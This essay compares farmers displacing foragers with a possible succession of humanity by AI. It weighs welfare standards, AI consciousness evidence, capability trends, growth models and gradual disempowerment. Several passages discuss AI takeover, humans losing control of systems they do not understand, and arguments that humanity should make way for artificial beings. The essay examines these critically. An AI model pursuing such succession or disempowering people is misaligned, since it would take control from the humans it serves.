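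Karnofsky's chart also shows life getting worse when farming began, but that dip reflects his own judgement. He based the line mainly on income per person, then added a bonus for foragers. He assumed that three quarters of them lived in nomadic, fairly equal bands, and that living this way was worth as much as a fourfold rise in income. He calls the bonus somewhat arbitrary. He also says that if he trusted the lowest estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, he might decide that health had been improving slowly all along.

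The journalist Matthew Yglesias explains in *Human history in the very long run* (2021) why better technology did so little for ordinary people for so long. The first farmers in a new area have plenty of land, so they can keep orchards and pasture and raise large families. Their grandchildren each have less land and must replace the orchards with grain, which feeds more people per acre but takes more work. Grain is also easy to steal or tax, because it ripens all at once and keeps well. Each improvement in farming therefore led to more people and richer rulers, while most families stayed about as poor as before.

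This ended only when production began to grow faster than population. Yglesias cites one account in which British workers' wages did not start rising until around 1840, nearly 6,000 years after farming reached Britain. He sees no sustained progress worldwide until the second half of the twentieth century.

In 1700, someone who judged farming by how the average person lived would have had good reason to agree with Diamond. The favourable verdict depends on the Industrial Revolution, which came more than eleven thousand years after the first fields, and nobody knows whether it was bound to happen.

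### How many people lived before the gains

The number of people who lived during the wait is uncertain by a factor of about two. The best-known estimate is in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which gives a total of 117 billion births up to 2022. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), from a website that tells the stories of randomly sampled lives, puts the total at only about 66 billion. Adding up their figures for each period gives the following:

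| Births | Population Reference Bureau | Random Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 9.0 billion (to 8000 BCE) | 2.9 billion (to 10,000 BCE) |
| From then until the industrial era | 92.6 billion (to 1850) | 44.6 billion (to 1800) |
| Since then | 15.4 billion (to 2022) | 18.3 billion (to 2026) |

The two estimates differ mostly because they assume different birth rates. If a population stays the same size, births must match deaths, so the yearly birth rate is one divided by life expectancy. The Population Reference Bureau assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people for everyone born before the year 1, which implies a life expectancy of 12.5 years. Random Lives found no documented population whose life expectancy stayed that low for long. It assumes 24 years for farmers, or about 42 births per 1,000, which fits census records from Roman Egypt and skeletons from several countries. Its lower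 total is therefore more believable, although it relies on an AI model's guesses for the number of people before 10,000 BCE. Those guesses make little difference because so few people were alive then.

Even on the lower estimate, about 45 billion people were born between the start of farming and the start of the long rise in living standards, more than twice as many as have been born since. Perhaps half of them died before age five. Not all the others were miserable, and some were foragers or kings, but very few had anything a modern reader would recognise as a benefit of progress.

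### Whether large technological changes usually hurt people first

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, David Manheim (2026) argues that the largest technological changes, including farming, harmed most of the people they first affected. He accepts that these changes were good in the long run. British factory towns in the nineteenth century had more pollution and disease, and more of their children died. Early writing mostly helped palaces and temples keep accounts and collect taxes, long before ordinary people could read for pleasure.

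Manheim also names technologies that helped people from the start, such as vaccines and sanitation. He thinks these do good directly, whereas inventions that increase production or help people organise tend to strengthen the powerful first. He also gives early benefits little weight, since farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods.

His evidence for the pattern is weak. He got the idea from farming and industry, so they can't also be used to test it, and he got the other examples from ChatGPT. When he asked it about each technology's effects, it listed mostly benefits, so he asked instead whether there was a plausible case that each had done more harm than good. He admits this was a leading question. His claim that farming brought ten thousand years of much worse health also overstates the skeletal evidence, since height in Europe had largely recovered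 by the Bronze Age.

One reader objected that Manheim should look at totals, because there were probably more well-off people in the year 1000 than there were people in total in 10,000 BCE. This is plausible, since on the population figures in Random Lives, only about 1.4% of people alive in the year 1000 would have had to be well off. Manheim replied that the larger total was little comfort to people alive now who expect their own lives to get worse.

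Another reader thought farming was worth a poorer diet because it meant fewer dead children and more family and friends. Manheim answered that rulers taxed the surplus away and farmers were stuck on their farms, and the reader conceded. The reader may have conceded too much, since settled Agta mothers end up with more living children than mobile mothers, though they also lose more children.

The most hopeful objection was that modern institutions can handle what earlier societies could not, as Norway has handled its oil. Manheim thinks Norway did well mainly because oil makes up less of its economy than it does in the countries that oil has ruined, but he agrees that regulation stopped the worst abuses of the Industrial Revolution. He offers two-to-one odds that people will widely agree AI did more harm than good for a time, even if it has led to a fairly good future by 2040.

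### Why being glad of the past proves little

Barnett is glad that his ancestors took up farming, and most people would probably say the same, but they would be glad about almost any past that had produced them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if your parents had conceived a child a month later than they did, the child would have been somebody else. Farming changed where people lived and whom they met for thousands of years, so without it nobody now alive would have been born. People today therefore cannot be better off than they would have been without farming, because they would never have existed. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

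If farming had never begun, different people would exist, and most of them would presumably be glad that it hadn't. People who enjoy their lives tend to be glad of whatever led to them, so they would be about as likely to be glad of farming if it had been bad as if it had been good. Their gladness is therefore at most weak evidence that farming was good.

R. Jay Wallace, who wrote a book about regret called *The View from Here*, explains how someone can be glad that something happened and still think it wrong. In one of his cases, a girl decides to have a baby while she is much too young to look after it properly. She comes to love the child, and the child is glad to be alive, so neither can wish she had decided otherwise. But Wallace (2016), in his *Précis of The View from Here*, denies that this justifies her decision after the fact. In another case, a friend breaks a promise to drive you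 to the airport, and the plane you miss then crashes. You can't be sorry that your friend let you down, but he still should have kept his promise.

Wallace concludes from this that our love for particular people may commit us to preferring that past atrocities happened, if those people would not exist otherwise. In a review in the *London Review of Books* (2014), Thomas Nagel calls this extravagant and suggests that our approval has something like a statute of limitations. He thinks we can treat the distant past as given and be glad of our lives without taking any attitude to the wars that led to them. For judging farming, it doesn't matter much which of them is right. On Wallace's view, people can be glad that farmers took the land and also think that taking it was wrong, while on Nagel's, their gladness about their own lives need not extend to what the farmers did.

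Being glad about the past is an even worse guide to the future. Wallace points out that a deaf man may be glad of his deafness, because it shaped everything he values in his life, and yet have good reason to choose a hearing implant for his deaf child. At the end of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett goes from being glad of the trade his ancestors made to being happy to make a similar one, but the first attitude is no reason for the second. Nor is gratitude that we expect people to feel later a reason to make the trade. Digital people in 2200 may be delighted that humans made way for them, but a girl of 14 can foresee that she would love her baby and still have good reason to wait.

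The people with the most reason to object to farming are also gone. Wallace thinks the young mother can be at peace with her decision, because the only person it wronged now prefers that she made it. He contrasts her with a version of the painter Gauguin who deserts his family and then paints masterpieces in Tahiti. Gauguin can't be simply glad, because his family are still there and still have a complaint against him. A forager whom farmers killed never came to prefer what happened to him. If he had no children, he left nobody to complain for him, and nobody raises his objection now even though it was never answered.

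Where descendants did survive, many can be glad of their lives and still condemn what led to them. Many Aboriginal people in Victoria would not exist if colonists had not come, yet the Yoorrook commission still called what the colonists did genocide.

### What could make up for the losses

Barnett and his critics may agree on all the evidence from skeletons and massacres and still disagree about whether farming was good, because they differ on what can make up for a loss.

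The standard most favourable to farming is total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. If farming had never begun and the number of foragers had stayed at its 10,000 BCE level, the figures from Random Lives imply about 1.7 billion births by 1800. The actual number was about 44.6 billion. Farming had therefore produced more total welfare by 1800 even if the average life during those centuries was worth only 4% as much as a forager's. If the average life was worse than no life at all, the extra people lowered the total.

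The repugnant conclusion is Parfit's name for the idea that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small one that flourishes. Yglesias points out that the spread of farming was close to a real case of what most people meet as a thought experiment.

Farming looks worse for total welfare once animals are included. Karnofsky leaves them out of his charts, partly because he considers factory farming so bad that it makes the overall trend hard to judge. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, which is more than the number of humans born since farming began, according to the figures in Random Lives. Barnett can't easily ignore this, because he argues in the case of AI that value isn't limited to humans. If chickens suffer and their suffering counts, he has to weigh it before he can call farming good overall.

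A rule of maximising total welfare would not protect people alive now. Their losses would count, but a large enough number of happy AIs could outweigh any loss, including everyone's death.

Economists often use a different standard, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under it, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Suppose 1,000 farmers each gain one unit of welfare from taking over a valley, and the 50 foragers who lived there lose 10 each. The farmers could make up the foragers' total loss of 500 and still keep half of their own gain of 1,000, so the takeover counts as an improvement even if the foragers get nothing.

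This standard doesn't fit the spread of farming well, because the largest gains went to people born thousands of years later, who could not compensate the foragers and would not have existed without farming. If only people alive at the time count, farming may often have failed the standard, since it took a long time to improve even the farmers' lives.

Present-day humans might do much better by this standard. If AI raised economic growth from 3% a year to 30%, as Barnett's tenfold increase would imply, the world economy would be about 14 times as large after ten years. A tenth of its output would be more than everything the world produces today. That would be ample to compensate people for lost wages, but it could not compensate anyone who had died.

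A stricter standard requires the winners to compensate the losers, which farmers rarely did. Some Batwa families received land after their eviction, and the Australian state of Victoria signed a treaty 190 years after the colonists came, but most displaced foragers got nothing. In prehistory, the best they could usually hope for was a place in a farming village. By this standard, the spread of farming was seldom acceptable, and AI would be acceptable only if people who lost their livelihoods received a real share of the wealth, for example through taxes or ownership, and not just a promise that AI would create enough for everyone.

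Finally, one could hold that foragers had rights that no benefit to other people could override. On this view, farmers did wrong wherever they killed foragers or drove them out by force, no matter how well the world did afterwards. Foragers who took up farming and farmers who settled empty land did nothing wrong.

It is hard to say what the foragers had a right to. Farming could support perhaps twenty times as many people on the same land, and some of the arriving farmers had hungry children. A right not to be killed is much easier to defend than a right of twenty people to keep everyone else out of a whole valley. The same distinction applies to AI. People plausibly have a right not to have a company risk their lives without their consent, but a translator has no right to keep her customers when a machine does the job better.

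Barnett is right that farming was good overall, if that means it led to far more human life, and eventually much better human life, than foraging could have supported. Counting the effects on animals could reverse that verdict. But farming took more than eleven thousand years to do much for the average person. The later gains also don't make up for what farmers did to foragers, because the foragers received none of them. Diamond is right about most of the people who lived in between, though "mistake" is the wrong word, as Assadi argues.

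This verdict supports premise 2 of the succession analogy, but it doesn't give people alive today a reason to accept succession. To give them one, Barnett would have to persuade them that a large enough benefit to others can justify a loss for which they get nothing in return.

### Whether the interests of new minds change the verdict

Successionists have an answer to this, which is that the others matter too. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any way that matters morally. Such AIs would deserve similar consideration, and their creators would probably owe them more than they owe to human strangers. (Whether AI systems have experiences at all is a separate question.)

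Some AIs might benefit more from the same resources than humans do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that humans have a limited lifespan and a limited capacity for joy, and that digital minds may not have these limits. If a digital mind got ten times as much well-being from each unit of electricity as a human would get from the food that electricity could produce, then anyone who wanted only the largest total well-being would give the electricity to the digital minds.

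The philosopher Derek Shiller's paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) applies this reasoning to replacing humanity with artificial beings. Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept, that we have a strong reason to make the world much better for future generations if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He then supposes that we will be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, and that their lives could be better than ours. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources.

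This is a better argument than the analogy with farming, because it doesn't depend on how an earlier succession went. But it assumes that a being that might exist has a claim to be created, which many people deny. In a letter about Nagel's review, Chris Belshaw suggests that there is no positive reason to start any life for the child's own sake. If that is right, AIs that don't exist yet could not require us to make room for them, though AIs that already exist could have strong claims on us.

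However, denying that extra lives are a benefit also removes the easiest defence of farming, which is that it made billions of lives possible. Nobody alive today would have existed without farming, so on this view it benefited hardly anyone except some of the people who lived through its arrival. Someone who wants to call farming good and succession bad therefore needs a reason other than that merely possible people don't count. There are several such reasons, and the most useful ones concern how succession would happen.

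One of Barnett's readers replied that killing everyone would prove that AIs were not worthy successors. It would be a monstrous wrong, and some evidence that the AIs valued little that we value. But it would not make their later lives worthless. Some farmers massacred their neighbours, and the joys of those farmers' descendants still count. The reader's objection is a good reason to stop such AIs from ever having the power to kill us, but a weaker reason to think that a universe containing only them would have no value.

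A stronger objection to the successionists' case comes from Kulveit, who distinguishes the claim that some form of succession could be good from the claim that the likely forms would be. Shiller assumes that humans choose their successors' traits and give up little to make way for them. A company that rushes out a system it doesn't fully understand, in order to beat a competitor, meets neither condition. A reader can therefore accept all of Shiller's reasoning and still oppose the kind of succession that competition would produce.

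In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit also argues that succession would be illegitimate. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to get their way mainly by force or trickery. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. He also warns that AIs may get better at persuading people that AIs deserve to inherit the world before anyone has learned whether they do. He is less convincing when he says that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here, because most of those ancestors were foragers, and many of them might have thought that farming betrayed them too.

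His strongest argument is that we may destroy something valuable before we understand it, and be unable to get it back. Suppose a world of AIs would be worth twice as much as a human one if the AIs are conscious, and nothing if they aren't. If there is a 60% chance that they are conscious, handing over the world now is worth 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for keeping it, so someone who cared only about the expected total would hand it over. But if people could wait and find out, they would hand it over only if the AIs turned out to be conscious, and the average would be 1.6.

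Waiting does harm, and Barnett would point to people who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. That is a reason to develop medical AI quickly, but someone can want the cures without wanting AI to succeed humanity.

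## How far the comparison carries over to AI

Even if farming was good overall, that is evidence about AI only if the causes of that outcome are also present with AI. Most differences between AI and farming don't affect the comparison. The important differences are in what determined how foragers fared, or in what made the later world worth having.

### What makes an analogy strong

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which draws on his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha explains how to find those differences. In an argument from analogy, we start with two cases that are alike in some ways and infer that the less familiar one shares a further feature of the better-known one.

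Counting similarities, as people often do, can be a misleading way to judge an argument from analogy, because some differences make the conclusion more likely. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today. Ancient Mars was warmer, so it resembled Antarctica less, but cold makes life harder.

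Bartha proposes two tests for an analogy. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that breaks it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. An analogy can show that an idea deserves attention without showing that it is likely.

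Barnett concludes that the end of a people need not be the end of all value. This was true of farming because the people who came afterwards could love, suffer and discover things, so the conclusion depends on the successors having experiences. Optimism about people alive today depends on whether the conditions that decided what happened to the foragers would also hold with AI. Farmers could feed far more people on the same land, they wanted land that foragers were using, and foragers usually had nobody to enforce their claim to it.

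### Barnett's own standard

In January 2024, two years before he compared humanity to a forager tribe, Barnett published the essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He complained that people treat analogies as arguments when they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack you as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't compared it to raising a golden retriever. He argued that the chimpanzee analogy is a fair way to show that an AI *could* turn on its makers, but that it gives no reason to think this is likely.

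Barnett accepted that analogies can explain a new idea or convey a picture, but he thought they generally make bad arguments when used in these ways. Analogies can also serve as examples in a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often something happens. Barnett thought this use weak too, unless someone deliberately looks for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest an unwelcome conclusion. Otherwise, he wanted direct arguments about AI itself.

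Barnett called his own forecast a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but one reader replied that it was an indirect form of reasoning by analogy. This objection has some merit, since nobody can yet observe the AI systems of 2040, and any forecast about them assumes that they will resemble something already known. Another reader suggested comparing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why the chosen one fits better.

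As an illustration, the comparison with foragers meets Barnett's standard, because a single example is enough to convey vividly that what seems like the whole world may be only part of it. But *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* also claims that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world, and Barnett works through only one case.

His choice of example also makes the conclusion more appealing. Farming is a comforting case because everyone who reads about it belongs to the side that won. If he had written instead that the world was much larger than the Neanderthals, who vanished after modern humans reached Europe, the logic would be the same, but few readers would feel reassured about their own prospects.

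Barnett could say that he never used farming to predict how AI will behave, and that his forecast of peace is separate. His earlier essay supports this. It describes AI systems that he expected to be developed within human society, trained on human data and shaped to do human jobs, under growing regulation. The farmers, by contrast, arrived as strangers. If he is right, the best reason for people alive now to be hopeful is that AI will not resemble the farmers.

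### Whether the newcomers are like us

Farmers and foragers were one species, so a forager could marry into a farming village, learn the work and have children there, and some did. Humans can't join the AI population this way unless it becomes possible to copy human minds into computers. They could still work alongside AI, but their children would be no better at competing with it than they were. This makes the outlook worse for people alive today than it was for foragers who took up farming, though it matters less to anyone who would have been driven out even if they could join.

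AI's differences from humans also remove some reasons for conflict. In the book chapter *Evolutionary Transition* (Antikythera), the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas points out that AIs have no reason to take our food or romantic partners. AIs also don't spread diseases like smallpox, and disease probably killed far more Aboriginal people in Victoria than settlers did. But AI systems need electricity, and data centres need land, as the colonists' sheep did.

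Researchers disagree about whether AI has experiences, whereas nobody seriously doubted that farmers did. The question matters particularly to Derek Shiller, the philosopher who argued for replacing humanity with artificial beings. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) tried to weigh the evidence without committing to one theory. It considered 13 views of consciousness, from scientific theories to the everyday idea that something is conscious if it seems like a person when you deal with it. Experts estimated how likely a system was to have each of many properties, such as an internal model of itself. The Digital Consciousness Model calculated what these estimates implied about the system's consciousness on each view, then averaged the results, giving more weight to views that a small group of experts found plausible.

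The evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. It was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Under some of the views considered, the evidence favoured consciousness in the 2024 models. The method passed a basic check, since it strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and very strongly in humans. But Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the probabilities, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024.

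*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) describes a search inside two language models for signals like the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience in people. The evidence was weak in Llama 2 and much stronger in Llama 3.1. The second model was both newer and ten times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design. Such signals might also occur in a machine that has no experience.

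More evidence may not end the disagreement soon. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), an optimist can argue that current systems behave coherently and that their reports about themselves match what they go on to do, while a sceptic can reply that developers in effect trained them to pass tests for seeming conscious, and that the deeper signs break down in unfamiliar situations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. Barnett's digital people would be future systems, and experts are much less sure about those, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out.

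This difference is critical to optimism about the future. The farmers who replaced foragers certainly had lives that could go well, so the only questions were how many people would live and how well. If AI systems feel nothing, a world containing only them has no one in it to benefit. The difference hardly matters for people alive today, because a machine doesn't need feelings to take over someone's job or outbid them for land.

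### Who makes the newcomers

Foragers on the Danube had no influence over what Anatolian farmers were like, but humans today write the software, choose the training data and decide which AI systems to release. If they do this well, they can build systems whose goals include human wellbeing. This is probably the most hopeful difference between the spread of farming and the rise of AI, and Barnett relied on it in 2024.

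How much it helps depends on how well developers can control what they make. Shiller and colleagues note that experts commonly say nobody fully understands how AI systems work internally. A developer can reward a model for behaving kindly in tests without knowing why it does so, or what it will do when the stakes are higher. Competition between companies also leaves developers less time to find out.

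Farming is a partial precedent for making something and then losing control over it, with AI corresponding to the crop rather than the farmer. By the time wheat depended on people to spread, they could not feed themselves without it. Agüera y Arcas takes up the anthropologist James C. Scott's question of whether people domesticated wheat or the reverse. Wheat changed how people spent their days even though it could not plan. AI systems can plan and model the people who use them, so a similar dependence on AI could be harder to manage.

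Only some humans build AI, just as only some foragers took up farming. The farmers who entered Europe were descended from Anatolian foragers, but this did not help the foragers in Germany. Most people today are in a similar position relative to the engineers of a few companies, except that they can vote, sue and refuse to buy.

### Speed and warning

Farming advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on the pace of AI for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to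 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

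At this rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years, about a thousandfold increase. The first farmers in Europe advanced about three kilometres in the same amount of time. The two speeds can't be compared directly, because one is growth in task length and the other is the spread of farming across land.

Rapid change from AI is mostly a danger to people alive now. Foragers had more ways to adapt where farming spread slowly, and laws, schools and trade unions also take years to change. But speed could avoid the worst feature of the shift to farming, which was that the benefits came thousands of years after the harm. If AI produces cures and wealth within a decade or two, many people who lose their jobs could live to benefit, provided they get a share.

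People can also see this change coming, whereas no one on the Neolithic frontier had regular reports on what farming would do next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress is running at roughly twice its earlier rate, probably in large part because AI now helps with AI research. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, less than a year away. He adds that governments could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could stop themselves.

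A warning helps people only if they can act on it, as the foragers of Denmark learned. Foresight also makes the comparison with farming less morally reassuring. Hardly anyone blames the first farmers for results they could not foresee, but that excuse is not available to a company that builds a product it expects to push people aside.

### Rival precedents

If the rise of farming is one of a class of precedents, the replacement of the Neanderthals is another. Modern humans spread into Europe more than 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone within several thousand years. Most people outside Africa today inherit about 2% of their DNA from them. Archaeologists still argue about whether competition, violence, a changing climate or the Neanderthals' own small numbers contributed most to their disappearance. If AI followed this precedent, a slightly less capable kind of mind would disappear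 even if nobody planned its destruction. The case resembles AI succession more closely than farming does in one way, since the two populations had been separate for hundreds of thousands of years and their minds may have differed. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because Neanderthals and modern humans could interbreed and both surely had feelings.

Humans could also fare as horses did when machines replaced them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell without violence, because owners stopped paying for their food once machines did the same work for less. An optimist could point instead to dogs, which live with a far more capable species and now vastly outnumber wolves, although people decide where they live and whether they breed. Horses and dogs never owned property or ran governments, so both precedents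 lack the main protections that humans have.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson places farming in a longer sequence of growth eras. He used estimates of world economic output over two million years, most of them derived from population size. In the model he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people foraged, every 909 years once farming dominated, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode that is still taking over. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each new era as in the one before.

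He combined the output of an old way of life, x, with that of a new one, y, using the formula:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two add up. If a is well above 1, the total stays close to whichever is larger, so the two are substitutes and the new one takes over abruptly. If a is below 1, each makes the other more productive, and the change is gradual. Hanson's best fit for a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Farming and foraging competed for the same land and workers. Factories, however, made tools for farmers, and better farming freed workers for the factories.

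Industry is the better precedent if AI makes human workers more productive, and farming is the better one if AI replaces them. Most people's descendants eventually did well out of industry. Barnett's forecast of tenfold growth, however, assumes AI that can substitute for human labour. On that assumption the comparison with farming is apt, but it gives people who live by their labour reason to fear AI.

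Hanson's numbers support only very rough forecasts. If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks, compared with about every two and a half years under Barnett's tenfold increase. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era within the next century. His preferred model also implied that the new era should have begun by 1976 or 1996.

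In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he guesses that era would start with whole brain emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers. He expects competition to give them low incomes, and thinks farmers' habits of self-sacrifice and self-control might suit them better than the relaxed ways of foragers. The comparison with farming fits emulations much better than language models, because an emulation would remember a human childhood and there would be more reason to think it could feel. So far, however, AI has advanced by training on text and other data rather than by scanning brains.

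Agüera y Arcas describes a friendlier sequence, in which farming, industry and AI are major evolutionary transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used that term for changes such as the origin of complex cells. In each transition, simpler things join into a larger whole, divide the work and develop new ways to store information. Farming joined humans to crops and animals, industry joined them to engines, and AI is joining them to electronic minds. He stresses that older forms often survive such changes. Bacteria, for example, are still everywhere long after complex cells evolved from simpler ones. He adds that AI depends on people, wheat and cows even more than people do.

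That dependence sets AI apart from farmers, who could do without foragers. But it may not last, since Antikythera's chapter also forecasts robots that will do an enormous range of physical work. Partners can also lose a great deal by joining together. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry say that the parts of the new whole can no longer reproduce on their own. Agüera y Arcas himself accepts Scott's view that farming devastated individual health and freedom, and says that nobody thinks battery chickens are winners just because there are so many of them.

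The symbiosis account has a bigger gap, because it assumes that humans will be inside the new partnership. The partners in the farming symbiosis were farmers, wheat and cattle. The foragers whom farmers displaced, whose fate Barnett's analogy is about, were outside it. Bacteria survived the rise of complex cells, but hardly anyone now lives by foraging.

### Why a few linked cases make a weak base rate

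Someone could follow Barnett's 2024 advice and list the great transitions of the human past: modern humans replaced Neanderthals, farmers replaced foragers, and industry transformed farming. Valuable life continued after all three, so the record appears to contain no failures.

Three cases is a very small sample, though. If changes of this kind turned out well only 37% of the time, three good results in a row would still happen about once in twenty. The cases are also not independent. Industry grew out of farming societies, and farming began among people whose ancestors had spread across the world long before, so the three cases may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

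The record also cannot include a failure that wiped out every creature able to keep count, because nobody would be left to record it. Counting only the changes that left survivors therefore makes such changes seem safer than they are.

The score also depends on what one counts. Life of value went on after all three transitions, but the earlier inhabitants kept their place in the world in perhaps only one. The Neanderthals vanished and foragers lost nearly all their land, while farming families mostly became industrial ones. Both scores come from the same history, so one can't use that history to decide which score should comfort or worry anybody.

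The data behind the larger patterns are also poor. A growth modeller who commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* wrote that they are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. Even a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Hanson's paper tested a rival curve, in which growth keeps accelerating smoothly, that fitted two million years of history with an average error of 10% but reached infinite output in 2004.

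### Which evidence about foragers applies to AI

Much of the evidence about foragers doesn't carry over to AI. AI will not bring the starchy food and dirty villages that damaged early farmers' health, so those farmers' skeletons are not evidence that health will be better or worse in 2040. The share of forager ancestry in later populations has no counterpart either, because AI systems don't have children with humans.

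It is harder to say whether the slow arrival of farming's benefits carries over to AI. Population growth used up most of farming's early gains, but human birth rates are now falling in most countries, so population growth is unlikely to use up people's gains from AI. It could still use up the AIs' own gains, because software can be copied in minutes. If digital minds multiply until each earns only enough to pay for its electricity, they might wait a long time for better lives, as farmers did, and many of the lives in Barnett's larger world might be poor.

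The evidence about land and power carries over best. At the Cape and in Victoria, foragers lost because newcomers could use the same ground more profitably, moved faster than the foragers could adapt, and answered to no authority willing to stop them. None of this required the newcomers to be human or anyone to hate the foragers. The same thing could happen wherever AI systems, or their owners, can get more out of land, energy or political influence than other people can. But humans today start from a much stronger position than the San did, because they own nearly everything, write the laws and can still switch the AI systems off.

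## What the forager record implies for peaceful coexistence with AI

The history of farming was often violent, so it can't support Barnett's prediction that humans and AIs will live together peacefully. His reasons, given in comments on discussion forums, concern law and trade. He expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, find jobs and buy what they want, because both sides gain from exchange.

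Barnett also distinguishes two ways humans could lose power. AIs might take it by force, which he considers wrong but unlikely. Or people might willingly hand it over through legal and economic processes, which he thinks would probably be good, or at least neutral. So the peaceful coexistence he predicts doesn't mean that humans stay in charge, with AIs as their assistants.

### Losing a country without a war

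The Ainu of northern Japan lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, and also grew some crops. In 1869 the Japanese government took formal control of their island, without needing a war of conquest, and named it Hokkaido. Officials declared that the land the Ainu used belonged to the state, gave or sold it to settlers, and restricted deer hunting and salmon fishing. In 1899 a new law offered each Ainu household up to about five hectares if the family farmed it, but settlers already had much of the best land. By then the Ainu were about 2% of the island's population.

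The legal scholar J. M. Ramseyer argued in 2026 that peoples like the Ainu did badly under colonial rule because hunter-gatherers had no concept of owning land and so could not use rational colonial laws. If he were right, humans would have less reason to worry about AI, since they invented property law and understand it well. Zancan (2026) rejects this account in *Hunter-gatherer experiences of colonialism do not explain subsequent patterns of socio-economic development*, arguing that it distorts Ainu territoriality and farming and plays down how badly industrialisation disrupted the lives of millions of Japanese farther south. Those people had been familiar with land ownership for centuries, so understanding the rules evidently didn't protect everyone from a government that was rewriting them.

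Other foragers also lost their independence without a war. The San of Ghanzi became dependants of cattle farmers, and many foragers in Central Africa work for patrons who decide what they owe. These people have been much better off than the San whom commandos hunted at the Cape, so peace is well worth having, but it doesn't determine who owns the land or who gives the orders.

### How the same thing could happen to everyone

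Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity as a whole could lose its influence without any AI plotting against it. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But they think a bigger reason is that economies and governments can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep his army fed and reasonably loyal.

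If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to companies that don't, and governments worry about falling behind their rivals. Each decision to use more AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

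One remedy is for the government to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The payments might be generous for decades, but if they stopped, people could not threaten to strike, and AI police could make protest ineffective.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep a good income but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people start with all of the income in the economy, and their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 2%. People are richer, but AI systems or their owners decide what happens to nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable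 work and reach a wider public than ever, while their nations have little say in how the continent is run.

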